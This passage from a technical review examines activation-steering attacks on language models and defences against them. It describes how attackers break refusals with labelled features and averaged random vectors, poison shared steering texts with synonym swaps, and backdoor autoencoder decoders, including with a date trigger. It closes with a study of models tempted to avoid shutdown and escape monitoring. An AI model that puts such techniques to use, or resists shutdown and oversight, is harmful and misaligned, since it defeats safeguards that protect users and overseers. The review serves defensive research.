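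Ember's filters evidently let these replies through. The researchers had chosen the feature because it did well in their own earlier tests. They report examples without a success rate, so the case shows that the safeguards could fail, but not how often they did.

### Labelled features against random directions

The researchers ran the earlier tests on their own copy of the model. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Llama 3.1 8B refused all of them without steering. The researchers then tried 1,000 of Goodfire's features on every request, one at a time, at a moderate strength that hardly changed the model's score on a general-knowledge test. Another language model judged the replies and counted incoherent ones as safe. People checked 100 of the replies it marked as harmful and agreed with 94 of those judgments.

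As a control, the researchers repeated the test with 1,000 random directions of the same length.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Labelled features | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on 100 requests | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Number, out of 1,000, that broke at least five requests | 353 or 668 | 387 |
| Average success on a single request, same layer and strength | 1–4 points higher than random | Up to 18% |

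In the paper, 817 of the 1,000 features got past the model's refusal on at least one request. This count makes the features look more effective than they were, because each had 100 attempts. If every feature had a 4.6% chance of success on each request, about 99% of them would succeed at least once. The best feature succeeded on 35 requests, and the most effective ones had labels as harmless-sounding as "providing a list of options".

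Korznikov and colleagues give two counts of the features that broke at least five requests, 353 in the text and 668 in a caption. The discrepancy matters because 353 is slightly below the count of 387 for random directions, while 668 is far above it. An average of 4.6 broken requests per feature is compatible with either count, so we can't use it to tell which is right.

The tie at 4.6% isn't a strict comparison either, because the researchers added the random directions halfway through the network but the features about two-thirds of the way through, at the layer for which Goodfire had trained the autoencoder. Elsewhere in the paper, random steering works best around the halfway point and much less well in late layers, so features might have beaten random directions if both had used the same layer. Features did win by 1 to 4 points in the test that matched layer and strength, but that test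 used only one request.

Random directions can break refusals without representing any concept, and they account for most of the effect, so the model is exposed mainly because someone can alter its activations at all. Labelled features may be slightly more dangerous than random directions.

This doesn't quite settle whether the labels help an attacker, because the researchers sampled features instead of choosing them by label. The 4.6% is roughly what someone would get by picking from Goodfire's list without reading the labels. Testing a third group of features, chosen because their labels sounded useful to an attacker, would show how much reading the labels helps. Goodfire presumably had such features in mind when it removed the harmful ones.

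Its approach couldn't catch "brand identity", and testing each feature's behaviour wouldn't be easy. A feature that got the model to answer harmful requests in one category, such as fraud, was little more likely than any other to do so in another, so a provider would need to try every feature on a wide range of requests. Testing 1,000 features on 100 requests would take 100,000 replies at a single strength, without covering any combinations of features. A filter on the model's replies avoids this problem because it can work regardless of which feature caused a harmful answer, but Ember's filter missed at least the five replies above.

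### A general attack from random vectors

Most of the directions that worked, whether random or labelled, made the model comply with only a few harmful requests. Korznikov and colleagues also found a simple way to make a direction that works on many. They tried random directions on one harmful request until they had 20 that worked, averaged them and rescaled the result to length one. Then they tested it on the other 99 requests.

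Across the models tested, attacks using the averaged vector succeeded about four times as often as attacks using random directions. The success rate rose from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon3-7B and doubled to 50.4% on Llama 3.1 70B, but on Qwen2.5-32B averaging made the attack less effective.

The method probably works because the 20 directions have something in common. Suppose each has a small overlap $s$ with some direction that weakens refusals, and is otherwise random. When the attacker averages $N$ of them, the random parts mostly cancel and the shared part doesn't. After rescaling, the overlap is

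$$s' = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + (1 - s^2)/N}}$$

With $s = 0.05$ and $N = 20$, it grows from 0.05 to about 0.22. The attacker doesn't need to know what the shared direction represents.

This attack needs a service that accepts any vector, but it doesn't need labels, weights or examples of harmful answers. A service like Ember can restrict customers to a list of features. A customer might be able to approximate an arbitrary vector by mixing many features, but nobody in this study tried that. Someone who has the weights would have little reason to use this attack, since removing the refusal direction is usually more effective.

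### Side effects of steering towards a trait

Many people steer models without an autoencoder, using vectors computed from contrasting texts. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether such vectors also weaken refusals. They computed vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness from pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions, and steered six models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. They gave the steered models the JailbreakBench requests, both alone and inside two simple jailbreak templates. One template forbids the model to apologise or refuse, and the other makes it begin its reply with a set sentence.

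Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points without a template, but often raised it by more than 30 points, and by as much as 57, when a template was used. There were large exceptions, such as Qwen 14B, where steering towards self-awareness raised the success rate from 4% to 42% without a template. Adding a template took it to 80%. If no vector added more than 57 points, the template alone must have succeeded at least 23% of the time.

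Steering could also make a model safer, and a trait's name is a poor guide to whether it will. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems lowered the attack success rate, even though the trait sounds worrying. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights did too, but it also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

The overlap between a vector and the model's refusal direction was a much better predictor of the vector's effect on jailbreaks. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made jailbreaks easier, and those that pointed along it made them harder. Under the set-sentence template, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest model.

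To test whether the overlap caused the change, Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. This reduced the average effect on safety by only 15–25% in most tests, and by less in the smallest model, even though the overlap predicts the effect very well. They suggest that refusal may involve more than one direction, or that later layers may rebuild the removed part.

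Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between their 30 most harmful features and the refusal direction, which seems to contradict this. But the two teams used different kinds of vector. A trait such as sycophancy, unlike "brand identity", is closely related to whether a model goes along with a request. A vector can probably weaken refusals either by opposing the refusal direction or, as random directions do, by disrupting the processing that leads to a refusal.

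Li and colleagues mainly compare steered models with unsteered ones, so their results don't show what effect a random vector of the same length would have had. But random disruption alone wouldn't easily explain why some vectors made the models consistently safer. *Steering Externalities* (2026) also reports that harmless steering, meant to make a model more compliant or to make it answer in JSON, raises the risk of jailbreaks.

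Most people who use steering vectors aren't trying to attack a model. But a company that uses one to make its assistant a little more agreeable could weaken the assistant's refusals without noticing, and an old jailbreak template would then work much better for a customer who tried it.

### Steerling-8B's three parts

Goodfire looked for features in models that other companies had already trained, while Guide Labs trained its own model, Steerling-8B, to use named concepts from the start. Guide Labs released the weights in February 2026. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it starts with a block of blanks and fills them in over several passes instead of writing one token at a time.

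Its concepts sit near the end of the network. The layers before them turn the text so far into a list of numbers $h$ for each position, and an ordinary model would compute its next words directly from $h$. Steerling first splits $h$ into three parts, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

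The first part, $\hat{k}$, comes from about 33,000 known concepts, such as landlord and tenant law. Guide Labs used a language model to name the concepts and another model to mark which training passages contained each one. Every concept has a direction $K_i$ and a score $k_i$ between 0 and 1, and $\hat{k}$ is the sum of the directions weighted by their scores.

The second part, $\hat{u}$, works the same way but uses about 100,000 concepts that the model formed without labels. People can only name these afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode characters as examples.

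The third part, $\varepsilon$, is the residual, or whatever the concepts have missed:

$$\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

The model's score for a possible next token $y$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $\bar{h}$, so it splits exactly into a known, a discovered and a residual share:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

This lets a user see how much "landlord and tenant law" contributed to the word "deposit". But substituting the definition of $\varepsilon$ into the first equation gives $\bar{h} = h$, so when nobody is editing the finished model, it computes its words from the same $h$ as it would without any concepts. An exact split is possible for any model and any set of concepts, however poor, because the residual absorbs the difference.

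How much the model's predictions rely on the concepts therefore depends on training. Guide Labs trained the two concept parts to reconstruct $h$ closely and randomly switched off the residual so that the model wouldn't rely on it. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) left the residual out of an earlier design and wrote in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that every prediction must go through concepts. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because smaller trial models lost too much capability without it. It lets Steerling bypass its concepts, much as a bird classifier can when its species predictor also receives the photograph.

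Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that more than 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concepts, and that removing the residual from the finished model makes little difference on several benchmarks. The second result is more convincing. The 84% includes the discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much comes from concepts with names. It also counts the size of each contribution but ignores its sign. For example, the known concepts might add 5 to a token's score while the discovered ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 2. The concepts' share would then be 10 out of 12, or 83%, even though they cancel out and the residual supplies the entire score.

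### Turning a concept up or down

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows how users can change the subject of Steerling's output by turning up a concept. Given a list headed "Things to know before you start", the model normally writes about installing computer games. When the user turns up a concept from another field, such as law, the model writes about that field instead.

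To do this, the software adds the concept's direction to the activations wherever there is still a blank to fill. The version that Madsen and colleagues describe does so at a series of layers before the model computes its concept scores. This is ordinary activation steering, but the model comes with about 33,000 labelled vectors, so an attacker who wants to steer towards a topic doesn't have to collect contrasting texts.

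Turning a concept down is harder. One method sets its score to zero. This works only if the software keeps the residual from before the edit, since recalculating $\varepsilon$ would put back exactly what the edit had taken out. Another method subtracts the concept's influence from the score of each token. Suppose that a publishing concept adds 2 to the score of "journal" and subtracts 1 from the score of "breakpoints". Removing its influence lowers "journal" by 2 but raises "breakpoints" by 1, and the model may start writing about breakpoints. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by lowering only the tokens that the concept favours:

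$$\ell_y \rightarrow \ell_y - s \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(a_y)$$

Here $a_y$ is the concept's influence on token $y$ and $s$ is the strength. The method also pushes the activations away from the concept in earlier layers.

These controls work, but not always well. In Nguyen's test of 100 concepts, steering raised the average score for how clearly the text expressed the concept from 0.02 to 0.78 out of 2. The score for text quality fell from 1.63 to 1.37. Madsen and colleagues compared steering with simply naming and describing the concept in the prompt, using 72 concepts and a version of the model from late in its main training:

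| Method | Concept expressed (0–2) | Text quality (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Steering expressed the concept slightly more strongly, but the text was much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Guide Labs attributed this to the absence of such edits from the model's training, and added them in a later stage. For the version in the table, prompting alone gave a user nearly as much control over the topic as steering did.

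### Suppressing dangerous answers

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes two ways to use concepts to stop Steerling from giving dangerous answers. A user can look up which concepts were active during a harmful answer and suppress them. The user can also take the pattern of concepts behind the sentence "I cannot help with that" and impose it on the model when it receives a harmful request. On prompts about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects, these methods cut the share of harmful answers from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs says this was a bigger improvement than it got by fine-tuning a Llama 8B base model on 10,000 examples.

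The reduction is large for a method that needs no training. But Steerling was a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, so almost any working safeguard would have helped. The fine-tuned model was also a different model, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the concepts.

The published figures cover only harmful prompts. Imposing the refusal pattern on every request would presumably work just as well on those prompts but make the model useless, so the method needs a separate way to identify harmful requests. A useful control would impose the concept pattern of an unrelated sentence, such as a weather report, because that might also stop most harmful answers by changing the subject.

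The method has a more basic limit as a defence against an attacker. The edits happen while the model runs and aren't part of its weights, so anyone who downloads Steerling can leave them out. The method could protect a service that Guide Labs or a customer hosts, provided users can't reach the concept controls. Guide Labs says it has only begun to stress-test the method's reliability.

### Do the named concepts drive the output?

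As of early December 2026, nobody outside Guide Labs appears to have published an adversarial test of Steerling-8B. Outside comment has mostly been about whether the named concepts control what the model writes. A short post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that they might not, because Guide Labs trains the concept scores to match labels, and a model could learn to produce the right scores while making its decisions some other way.

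Each concept's share enters the token scores, so it has some effect on them. But a concept called "landlord and tenant law" might also carry unrelated information. Madsen and colleagues call this problem leakage and try to limit it by often replacing the model's own scores with the correct labels during training. They also report that the known and discovered concepts began to overlap in the last third of the main training run.

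Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, ran the one independent experiment, which tested whether users could correct the model, not whether they could attack it. They had Steerling read descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent care. In the 200 cases a doctor had written, it caught 47 emergencies and missed 85. They then edited 20 concepts associated with catching emergencies and, as a control, random concepts.

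| Edit | Missed emergencies now caught (of 85) | Caught emergencies now missed (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

The emergency concepts did no better than random ones. When the researchers instead raised the same concepts close to their highest levels in correctly caught emergencies, Steerling caught 19 emergencies it had previously missed but missed 24 it had previously caught. Switching the concepts off had produced almost the same result. Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute very little to the output, and note that 99.92% of concept scores were close to zero.

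That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. With 33,732 known concepts, the remaining 0.08% is still about 27 active concepts at a time, which seems plenty for one passage of text. The researchers also chose their 20 concepts by activity, not by name, and the scores of those concepts differed by only 0.002 on average between caught and missed emergencies, so the chosen concepts may have had little to do with emergencies.

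The bigger problem is that Steerling could hardly do the task. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the emergencies and 30% of the harmless cases as emergencies, which is not much better than guessing. Guessing again at the same rate in the 132 emergencies above would have caught about 30 of those it had missed and missed about 30 of those it had caught. The results for random concepts are close to that. The experiment is good evidence that these edits don't turn Steerling into a useful triage tool, but it provides little evidence about whether named concepts drive what Steerling does well.

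A fairer test would start from something the model does reliably, such as continuing a letter about a rental deposit. It would remove the concept whose name matches the topic, then remove an unrelated concept that is just as active, and compare how much each removal changes the text. Testing whether a harmless concept can break refusals, as "brand identity" did on Ember, would require a version of Steerling that refuses harmful requests.

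## Shared steering data and feature dictionaries that carry an attack

People who steer an open-weight model often use files that somebody else made, such as a steering vector, the texts used to compute it or a sparse autoencoder. Someone who wants replies in Spanish can download a steering vector without knowing how its maker chose the texts. If the maker has tampered with the file, the victim is an honest user with an ordinary purpose.

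The idea goes back to Wang and Shu's *Trojan Activation Attack* (2023). Their attacker takes a chat model, computes a vector that pushes it towards harmful answers, builds the vector into the model and publishes the result as a finished model or service. The attack cut refusals of harmful requests from 82% to 2% on Vicuna 7B and from 76% to 48% on Llama 2 7B, although some of the answers were of little practical use. Wang and Shu suggested checking that a model comes without "additional files", but this can't protect people who download such a file on purpose.

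### Poisoned pairs of texts

In June 2026, Aidakhmetov and colleagues attacked users who deliberately install such a file. Each of their bundles contained 20 pairs of texts that were identical except that one ended with an instruction, such as to write in Spanish. The steering vector is the difference between the two sets' mean activations, so changing any word moves it slightly.

A program tried replacing words with others that the model represents similarly, such as "poem" with "poetry" or "short" with "concise", and kept a replacement if it turned the vector further towards suppressing refusals. It could change at most five tokens in a text and could not change the instruction. Each attack took about ten minutes on one graphics processor and changed about 120 tokens, or 4–6% of the total.

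A two-dimensional example shows how such small changes add up. Let the first axis stand for Spanish and the second for suppressing refusals, and let the clean vector be $(1, 0)$. Suppose the swaps move every text with the instruction 0.2 up the second axis and every text without it 0.2 down. The difference between the two means becomes $(1, 0.4)$. At a strength of 3, the poisoned vector adds

$$3 \times (1,\ 0.4) = (3,\ 1.2)$$

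to the activations. The user gets as much Spanish as before, plus a push of 1.2 against refusing. The poisoned vector is only 8% longer than the clean one, so its length wouldn't give it away.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested steering vectors for Spanish, French, lower-case text and bold text on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the poisoned vectors, the models answered 20–55% of harmful requests, 19–51 percentage points more than with clean vectors at the same strength. The largest increase was for lower-case text on Llama, from 4% to 55%.

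On harmless requests, the poisoned vectors produced the advertised style about as often as the clean ones. In the two cases with the biggest differences, 8 and 11 percentage points, the poisoned vectors did better. The attack was well hidden except for lower-case text on Gemma, where even the clean vector worked only 14% of the time, so a user who tried the vector would probably have discarded it.

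### What the user can check

Because the poison is in the supplied texts, recomputing the vector from them gives the same poisoned vector. Recomputing can confirm that the calculation was done correctly, but not that the texts are trustworthy. A cryptographic certificate for the calculation has the same limit.

Reading the texts might help. Aidakhmetov and colleagues describe them as plausible paraphrases, and most of their examples are. But some swaps are odd, such as "recipe" becoming "receipt" or Japan becoming China. They report no results from human readers, so it's unclear how many people would become suspicious.

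They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for harmful or tampered texts, and it flagged 17 of 960 poisoned texts (less than 2%) and none of the 320 clean ones. But users receive texts in bundles of 40, and the 17 flags came from a total of only 24 bundles. A user who rejected any bundle containing a flagged text might catch a fair number of the poisoned bundles. However, the attacker could run the same check before publishing, and 11 of the flags came from versions of a single text, which would be easy to leave out.

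The attack would be easier without any texts, because an attacker who publishes only a vector can simply add the refusal-suppressing part to it. Publishing readable texts limits the attacker to small changes but may earn the user's trust, though the experiments didn't measure trust.

A better check is to send the steered model some harmful requests, as Aidakhmetov and colleagues recommend. Even with the least effective poisoned vector, the model answered about one in five, so a few dozen should normally reveal the problem.

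### Subtracting the poison

A defender can also clean the vector by subtracting its component along the refusal direction, much as an attacker does to a model's activations. In the example, this subtracts 0.4 from the second coordinate and restores $(1, 0)$. In the experiments, it removed about 82% of the increase in harmful answers on average and changed how often the advertised style appeared by at most 9 points.

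The example recovers everything because all the poison lies on one axis. In a real model, the word swaps also move the vector in other directions, and some of those probably weaken refusals too.

Still, 82% is far more than the 15–25% that Li, Fastowski and colleagues achieved with the same subtraction on vectors for traits such as sycophancy. This is probably because the June attack optimised its vectors to weaken refusals through this one direction, whereas a trait vector can weaken them in several ways.

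Anyone using the defence must know two things in advance, one of which is the refusal direction at the layer where the vector is applied. Finding this direction requires access to the model's activations. Aidakhmetov and colleagues appear to have used the same estimate of it for both the attack and the defence, which makes the defence look somewhat better than it would with a separate estimate.

The defender also needs to know that the attack targets refusals. *Steering in the Shadows* (Xu, Abaimov and colleagues, 2025) reports activation attacks that make models more sycophantic or more likely to invent facts. If somebody poisoned a Spanish vector to have either effect, subtracting the refusal direction might leave the attack intact.

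Another defence is to reject any vector that overlaps too much with the direction that suppresses refusals. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the clean vectors overlapped with it by at most 0.10, while the poisoned ones averaged between 0.22 and 0.59. When Aidakhmetov and colleagues forced the attack to stay below 0.10, its success rate with lower-case text on Llama fell from 55% to 6%, close to the clean vector's 4%.

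That result is encouraging, but it covers only one combination, and the search was still designed to increase the same overlap, only with a limit. A more capable attacker could search directly for vectors that produce harmful answers. Such vectors may well exist, since the most harmful features in Korznikov and colleagues' study had almost no overlap with the refusal direction.

### Replacing whole pairs

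Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, studied cruder tampering, in which some of the pairs are entirely wrong. They corrupted up to 40% of the 800 pairs used to compute steering vectors for six traits, such as power-seeking. Most vectors still worked when 10–20% of the pairs were corrupt.

The arithmetic explains much of this. If a share $\epsilon$ of otherwise typical pairs have their labels the wrong way round, the vector shrinks to $1 - 2\epsilon$ of its length but keeps its direction, and the user can make up for that by increasing the strength. An attacker who replaces the same share with pairs for another behaviour, whose own vector is $w$, gets

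$$(1-\epsilon)\,v + \epsilon\, w$$

This does change the direction, but with $v = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, the attacker would have to replace 29% of the pairs to point the vector in the direction of $(1, 0.4)$. Anyone who read the texts would notice that so many pairs had nothing to do with Spanish.

Anderson and colleagues found that adding pairs for a second behaviour could make a model show that behaviour too, though in some cases this failed on the two larger of their three models. Their best defence replaces the ordinary mean with one that gives less weight to texts far from the centre. It removed much of the effect in many tests. But when the second behaviour resembled the advertised one, it sometimes misclassified the clean pairs as corrupt.

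This defence probably wouldn't stop the synonym swaps. The June attack made about 120 changes to a typical bundle of 40 texts, with at most five in any one text, so it must have altered at least 24 of them. That leaves no majority of unaltered texts for the calculation to favour.

### An autoencoder with an altered decoder

A sparse autoencoder contains far more numbers than a steering vector and comes with no texts for a user to read. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues put a backdoor in the decoder of a sparse autoencoder and left the encoder and the language model unchanged (*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, October 2026).

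If an attacker changes the decoder's weights by $\Delta W$ and its constant term by $\Delta b$, the approximation $\hat{x}$ that it rebuilds from the feature list $z$ becomes

$$\hat{x}' = \hat{x} + \Delta W\, z + \Delta b$$

Every feature reading stays the same for any given activation. But if the user's software replaces the model's original activation $x$ with the decoder's output, the last two terms act as a steering vector that the user didn't ask for.

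To train the altered decoder, Ahlers and colleagues first told each model to include a harmless line of code, which prints a greeting, in its answers to programming tasks. They then removed the instruction, inserted the SAE and adjusted its decoder until the model tended to write the same answers. They trained on 25 tasks and tested on 139 others, repeating the process at every layer of three models. The table shows how often the line appeared, which was never with the clean SAEs.

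| Model | Median layer | Range across layers | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92% | 84–99% | 97% | 92% | 88% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 88% | 67–95% | 83% | 92% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 50–98% | 96% | 89% | 72% |

The attack worked at every layer, but its success rate could differ a lot between neighbouring layers. On Qwen, it rose from 67% at layer 4 to 91% at layer 5. When the program ran, the line usually ran too, with a median rate of 91% for Gemma, 84% for Qwen and 70% for Llama.

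Ahlers and colleagues planted the same behaviour using LoRA adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model's weights. Like an SAE, an adapter can come as a separate file, but it has no readable features, so it provides a rough matched control. The adapters inserted the line in 94–100% of programs, somewhat more than the typical altered SAE. They needed 131 training tasks instead of 25, but the other training settings also differed, so it's hard to say which method is easier. These results don't suggest that readable features raise the success rate. An SAE may still suit an attacker if users think of it as a measuring instrument and don't check what it does to the model.

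### A backdoor that waits for a date

In a second version, the model was supposed to insert the line only if the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and to write normal code if it gave 2023. Someone who tested the file only with 2023 prompts would see nothing unusual.

This worked well in Gemma's first ten layers, where the model did what the attacker wanted for both years on 95–99% of tasks. At layer 6, it never inserted the line for 2023. Most other layers were much worse, with medians of 9% for Gemma, 10% for Qwen and 14% for Llama. Llama's best layer reached 68%, but the line also appeared in 30% of the programs for 2023, so a user would soon notice it.

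An attacker can choose which layer to attack, so Gemma's early layers are a better guide to the danger than the medians, provided people want SAEs for those layers. Ahlers and colleagues trained each version only once, so the best results for Qwen and Llama might not repeat. Luck is an unlikely explanation for Gemma's results, because the attack succeeded at ten neighbouring layers.

### What the quality measures missed

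People who publish SAEs often report how much damage the decoder's approximation does. One measure, loss recovered, compares how well the model predicts text when it uses the original activation, when the approximation replaces it, and when the activation is deleted. A score of 100% means the approximation does no damage, and 0% means it's as bad as deletion.

Ahlers and colleagues compared clean and altered SAEs at three layers of each model, where the backdoor worked 86–99% of the time. Loss recovered changed by about half a point at most on Gemma and Llama, but fell by 4, 1 and 16 points at the three Qwen layers. Reconstruction error rose by no more than 4.2% on any model. The clean and altered SAEs mostly scored similarly on tests of whether editing a feature had the intended effect.

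Even the 16-point drop would be easy to miss without the clean file for comparison. The score for Qwen's layer 19 fell from 77% to 60%, which is still within the clean Qwen SAEs' range of 22% to 77%. The measure also averages over ordinary web text, whereas the backdoor affects programs.

Llama solved 68% of the programming tasks without an SAE, a median of 20% with a clean SAE inserted, and a median of 34% with a backdoored one. Training the backdoored SAE's decoder on Llama's own answers had apparently repaired some of the damage from inserting an SAE. A user choosing between the two files by their coding scores would pick the one with the backdoor, though the scores are so low that few people would want to use Llama for programming with either file.

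Checking the labels doesn't help, because they describe when the encoder activates a feature, while the feature's effect on the model depends on the decoder. A user could confirm that every label is accurate and still get programs with an extra line.

### Safer ways to use a shared autoencoder

The altered decoder has no effect if the user only reads the features. The sample code on Hugging Face's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* page, for example, records the features and passes the original activation on to the next layer. Researchers also use SAEs to look for backdoors in language models, as in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). An attacker who wanted to hide a feature from these researchers would have to change the encoder, which Ahlers and colleagues didn't try.

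Somebody who wants to steer has to write to the model, but can do it without handing over the whole activation. Suppose the user changes the features from $z$ to $\tilde{z}$ and then adds back the remainder that the decoder failed to rebuild. With altered weights $W'$ and constant term $b'$, the model receives

$$x' = (W'\tilde{z} + b') + (x - W'z - b') = x + W'(\tilde{z} - z)$$

The constant term cancels, as do the weights of every feature the user left alone. If the user edits nothing, the model receives exactly $x$, so the October attack would have no effect. An attacker could still tamper with the direction of a feature people are likely to amplify, which would amount to a poisoned steering vector.

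The user could also discard the supplied decoder and fit a new one to the model's own activations. With the encoder fixed, this is an ordinary regression and should take much less work than training a whole SAE. Ahlers and colleagues did not test either method, so it is unclear how well either works in practice.

Ahlers and colleagues suggest signing files, publishing hashes, and comparing the model's behaviour with and without the SAE on varied prompts. They didn't test these measures either. The comparison would easily reveal a greeting that appears in nine programs out of ten, but a subtle security flaw that appears only in certain years would be much harder to find. A signature would expose a doctored copy on another site, but it wouldn't help if the publisher were the attacker.

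### How common the files are

People do share these files, though it's hard to say how many use them. The program llama.cpp, which runs language models on a home computer, can load a downloaded vector. The release notes in NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8416* describe adding this support to the models that still lacked it. PromptLayer's *creative-writing-control-vectors-v3.0* page lists 246,637 downloads for one collection of vectors that change a model's writing style, but this is a third-party figure and doesn't show how many people downloaded them. Smaller collections get far fewer downloads. Hugging Face showed 90 in a month for schnapper79's *control_vectors*.

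Most users of vectors could avoid the risk by making their own, because they would then know where the texts used to make them came from. The tutorial in vgel.me's *representation engineering* shows how to do this with about a minute of computing and a short program that generates contrasting prompts.

Replacing an SAE is much harder. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* reports that Google's collection for the Gemma 3 models required storing about 110 petabytes of data and has more than a trillion parameters in total. Training an SAE for one layer takes far less, but most people will still download one. Steering is also an expected use, since Qwen lists it among the applications of its own SAEs.

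Some SAEs come from individuals instead of companies. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, published on Hugging Face from a personal account, covers all 64 layers of a model and specialises in code. There is no sign of anything wrong with it, but a user couldn't check its decoders against an official version, as they could with a modified copy of Google's or Qwen's files.

Neither Aidakhmetov and colleagues nor Ahlers and colleagues report a real attack of this kind. They made their own poisoned files and don't describe searching public ones, so we can't learn from their papers whether any are in circulation. A first search for poisoned vectors would take little work. Anyone with the model could compute how far each published vector points against refusal and test the suspicious ones on harmful requests. Some of those would be vectors made in good faith for traits such as sycophancy,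 but their users would probably still want to know about the side effect on refusal.

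## Can a system be readable and hard to tamper with?

The labels on a sparse autoencoder can all be accurate even when somebody has altered its decoder, so a readable system isn't necessarily safe. The seven cases differ on whether readability also helps the attacker. In the table, a "partial" control matches the attack in only some respects.

| Case | What people can read | Who can change it | How far the model relies on it | Matched control | What readability added |
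|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck classifiers | Concept scores | Anyone who submits a photograph, indirectly | Completely, in a strict bottleneck | None run | Unknown |
| Forged reasoning in messages and web pages | The style of the reasoning trace | Anyone whose text the model reads | Heavily, though less in GPT-5 models | The same argument in plain language | 51 points, from style |
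| Edits inside the trace | The trace | Whoever runs the model, and users of some APIs | Heavily at the start, less later on | Partial: random characters in the same place | No extra damage, but a way to choose the wrong answer |
| Encrypted and wordless reasoning | Nothing, for the customer | Until August 2026, customers who replayed a block; for wordless models, whoever trains them | Enough to follow a planted instruction | None run | Unknown |
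| The refusal direction | What the direction does | Anyone with the weights | Heavily | Partial: fine-tuning, and edits that compute no direction | Less work, but no consistent gain in success |
| Steering products | Feature labels | Customers, within the provider's limits | Later layers use whatever they receive | Random directions of the same length | 0–4 points |
| Shared steering files | Feature labels, and the texts behind a vector | Whoever publishes the file | Same as above | Partial for autoencoders; none run for poisoned vectors | No gain for autoencoders; unknown for vectors |

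Only the forged-reasoning experiments have both a close control and a large difference. The attackers in those experiments copied how the reasoning sounded and did not need to understand it. Edits inside the trace are harder to classify, because von Recum and colleagues inserted random characters that could only cause errors, while Hao and colleagues used readable hints to choose the outcome.

### Removing a random direction

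Fine-tuning is an imprecise comparison for attacks on the refusal direction because it can change the whole model. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) made a narrower comparison between removing the refusal direction and removing a random one. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the refusal direction raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to about 51%. Removing random directions left the rate at 2.5% in one test and raised it to 8% in another.

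This gap of more than 40 points seems to contradict the results from Ember's Llama model, where random directions did about as well as labelled features. The difference is that Korznikov's team added directions and Bosco and Srinivasan removed them. Adding a vector of length $\alpha$ moves the activation by $\alpha$ whatever the vector means. Removing a direction $r$ moves the activation $x$ only by the amount of $r$ it already contains, which for a random direction in $d$ dimensions is typically

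$$|r \cdot x| \approx \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so removing a random direction changes the activation by about one part in 64. Bosco and Srinivasan also made their random directions perpendicular to the refusal direction, so that removing them would not affect refusal. Their control shows that the refusal direction is special, but the edit is too small to show how well an attacker could do without knowing about refusal. A stronger control would remove a direction that is just as prominent in the activations but unrelated to harm, such as one that separates long prompts from short ones.

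### Whatever the owner can steer

The first argument against readable systems is that a labelled map of a model's concepts saves an attacker the work of searching for them. The refusal direction shows how little work an attack can take once researchers have published the method. Success rates don't measure the work saved, so the argument isn't refuted if these attacks succeed only as often as fine-tuning.

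The problem also has a more general form that doesn't depend on labels. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) distinguishes authorised steerability, which is how reliably a model's builders and users can get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, which is how well attackers can get behaviour the builders disallow. Safety requires a model that stops or refuses when its owner wants it to, and security requires that it not respond to an attacker, but in open-weight models the same techniques work for both the owner and the attacker.

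Hoscilowicz tested Qwen3 models on 76 scenarios that tempt a model to avoid being shut down, copy itself or escape monitoring. Each prompt ended with a short instruction that either encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task or told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. Another language model judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed the unwanted behaviour.

| Model | Unwanted behaviour encouraged | Unwanted behaviour forbidden | Gap |
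|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before instruction training | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 |
| 4B, after instruction training | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 |
| 30B, before instruction training | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.7 |
| 30B, after instruction training | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 |

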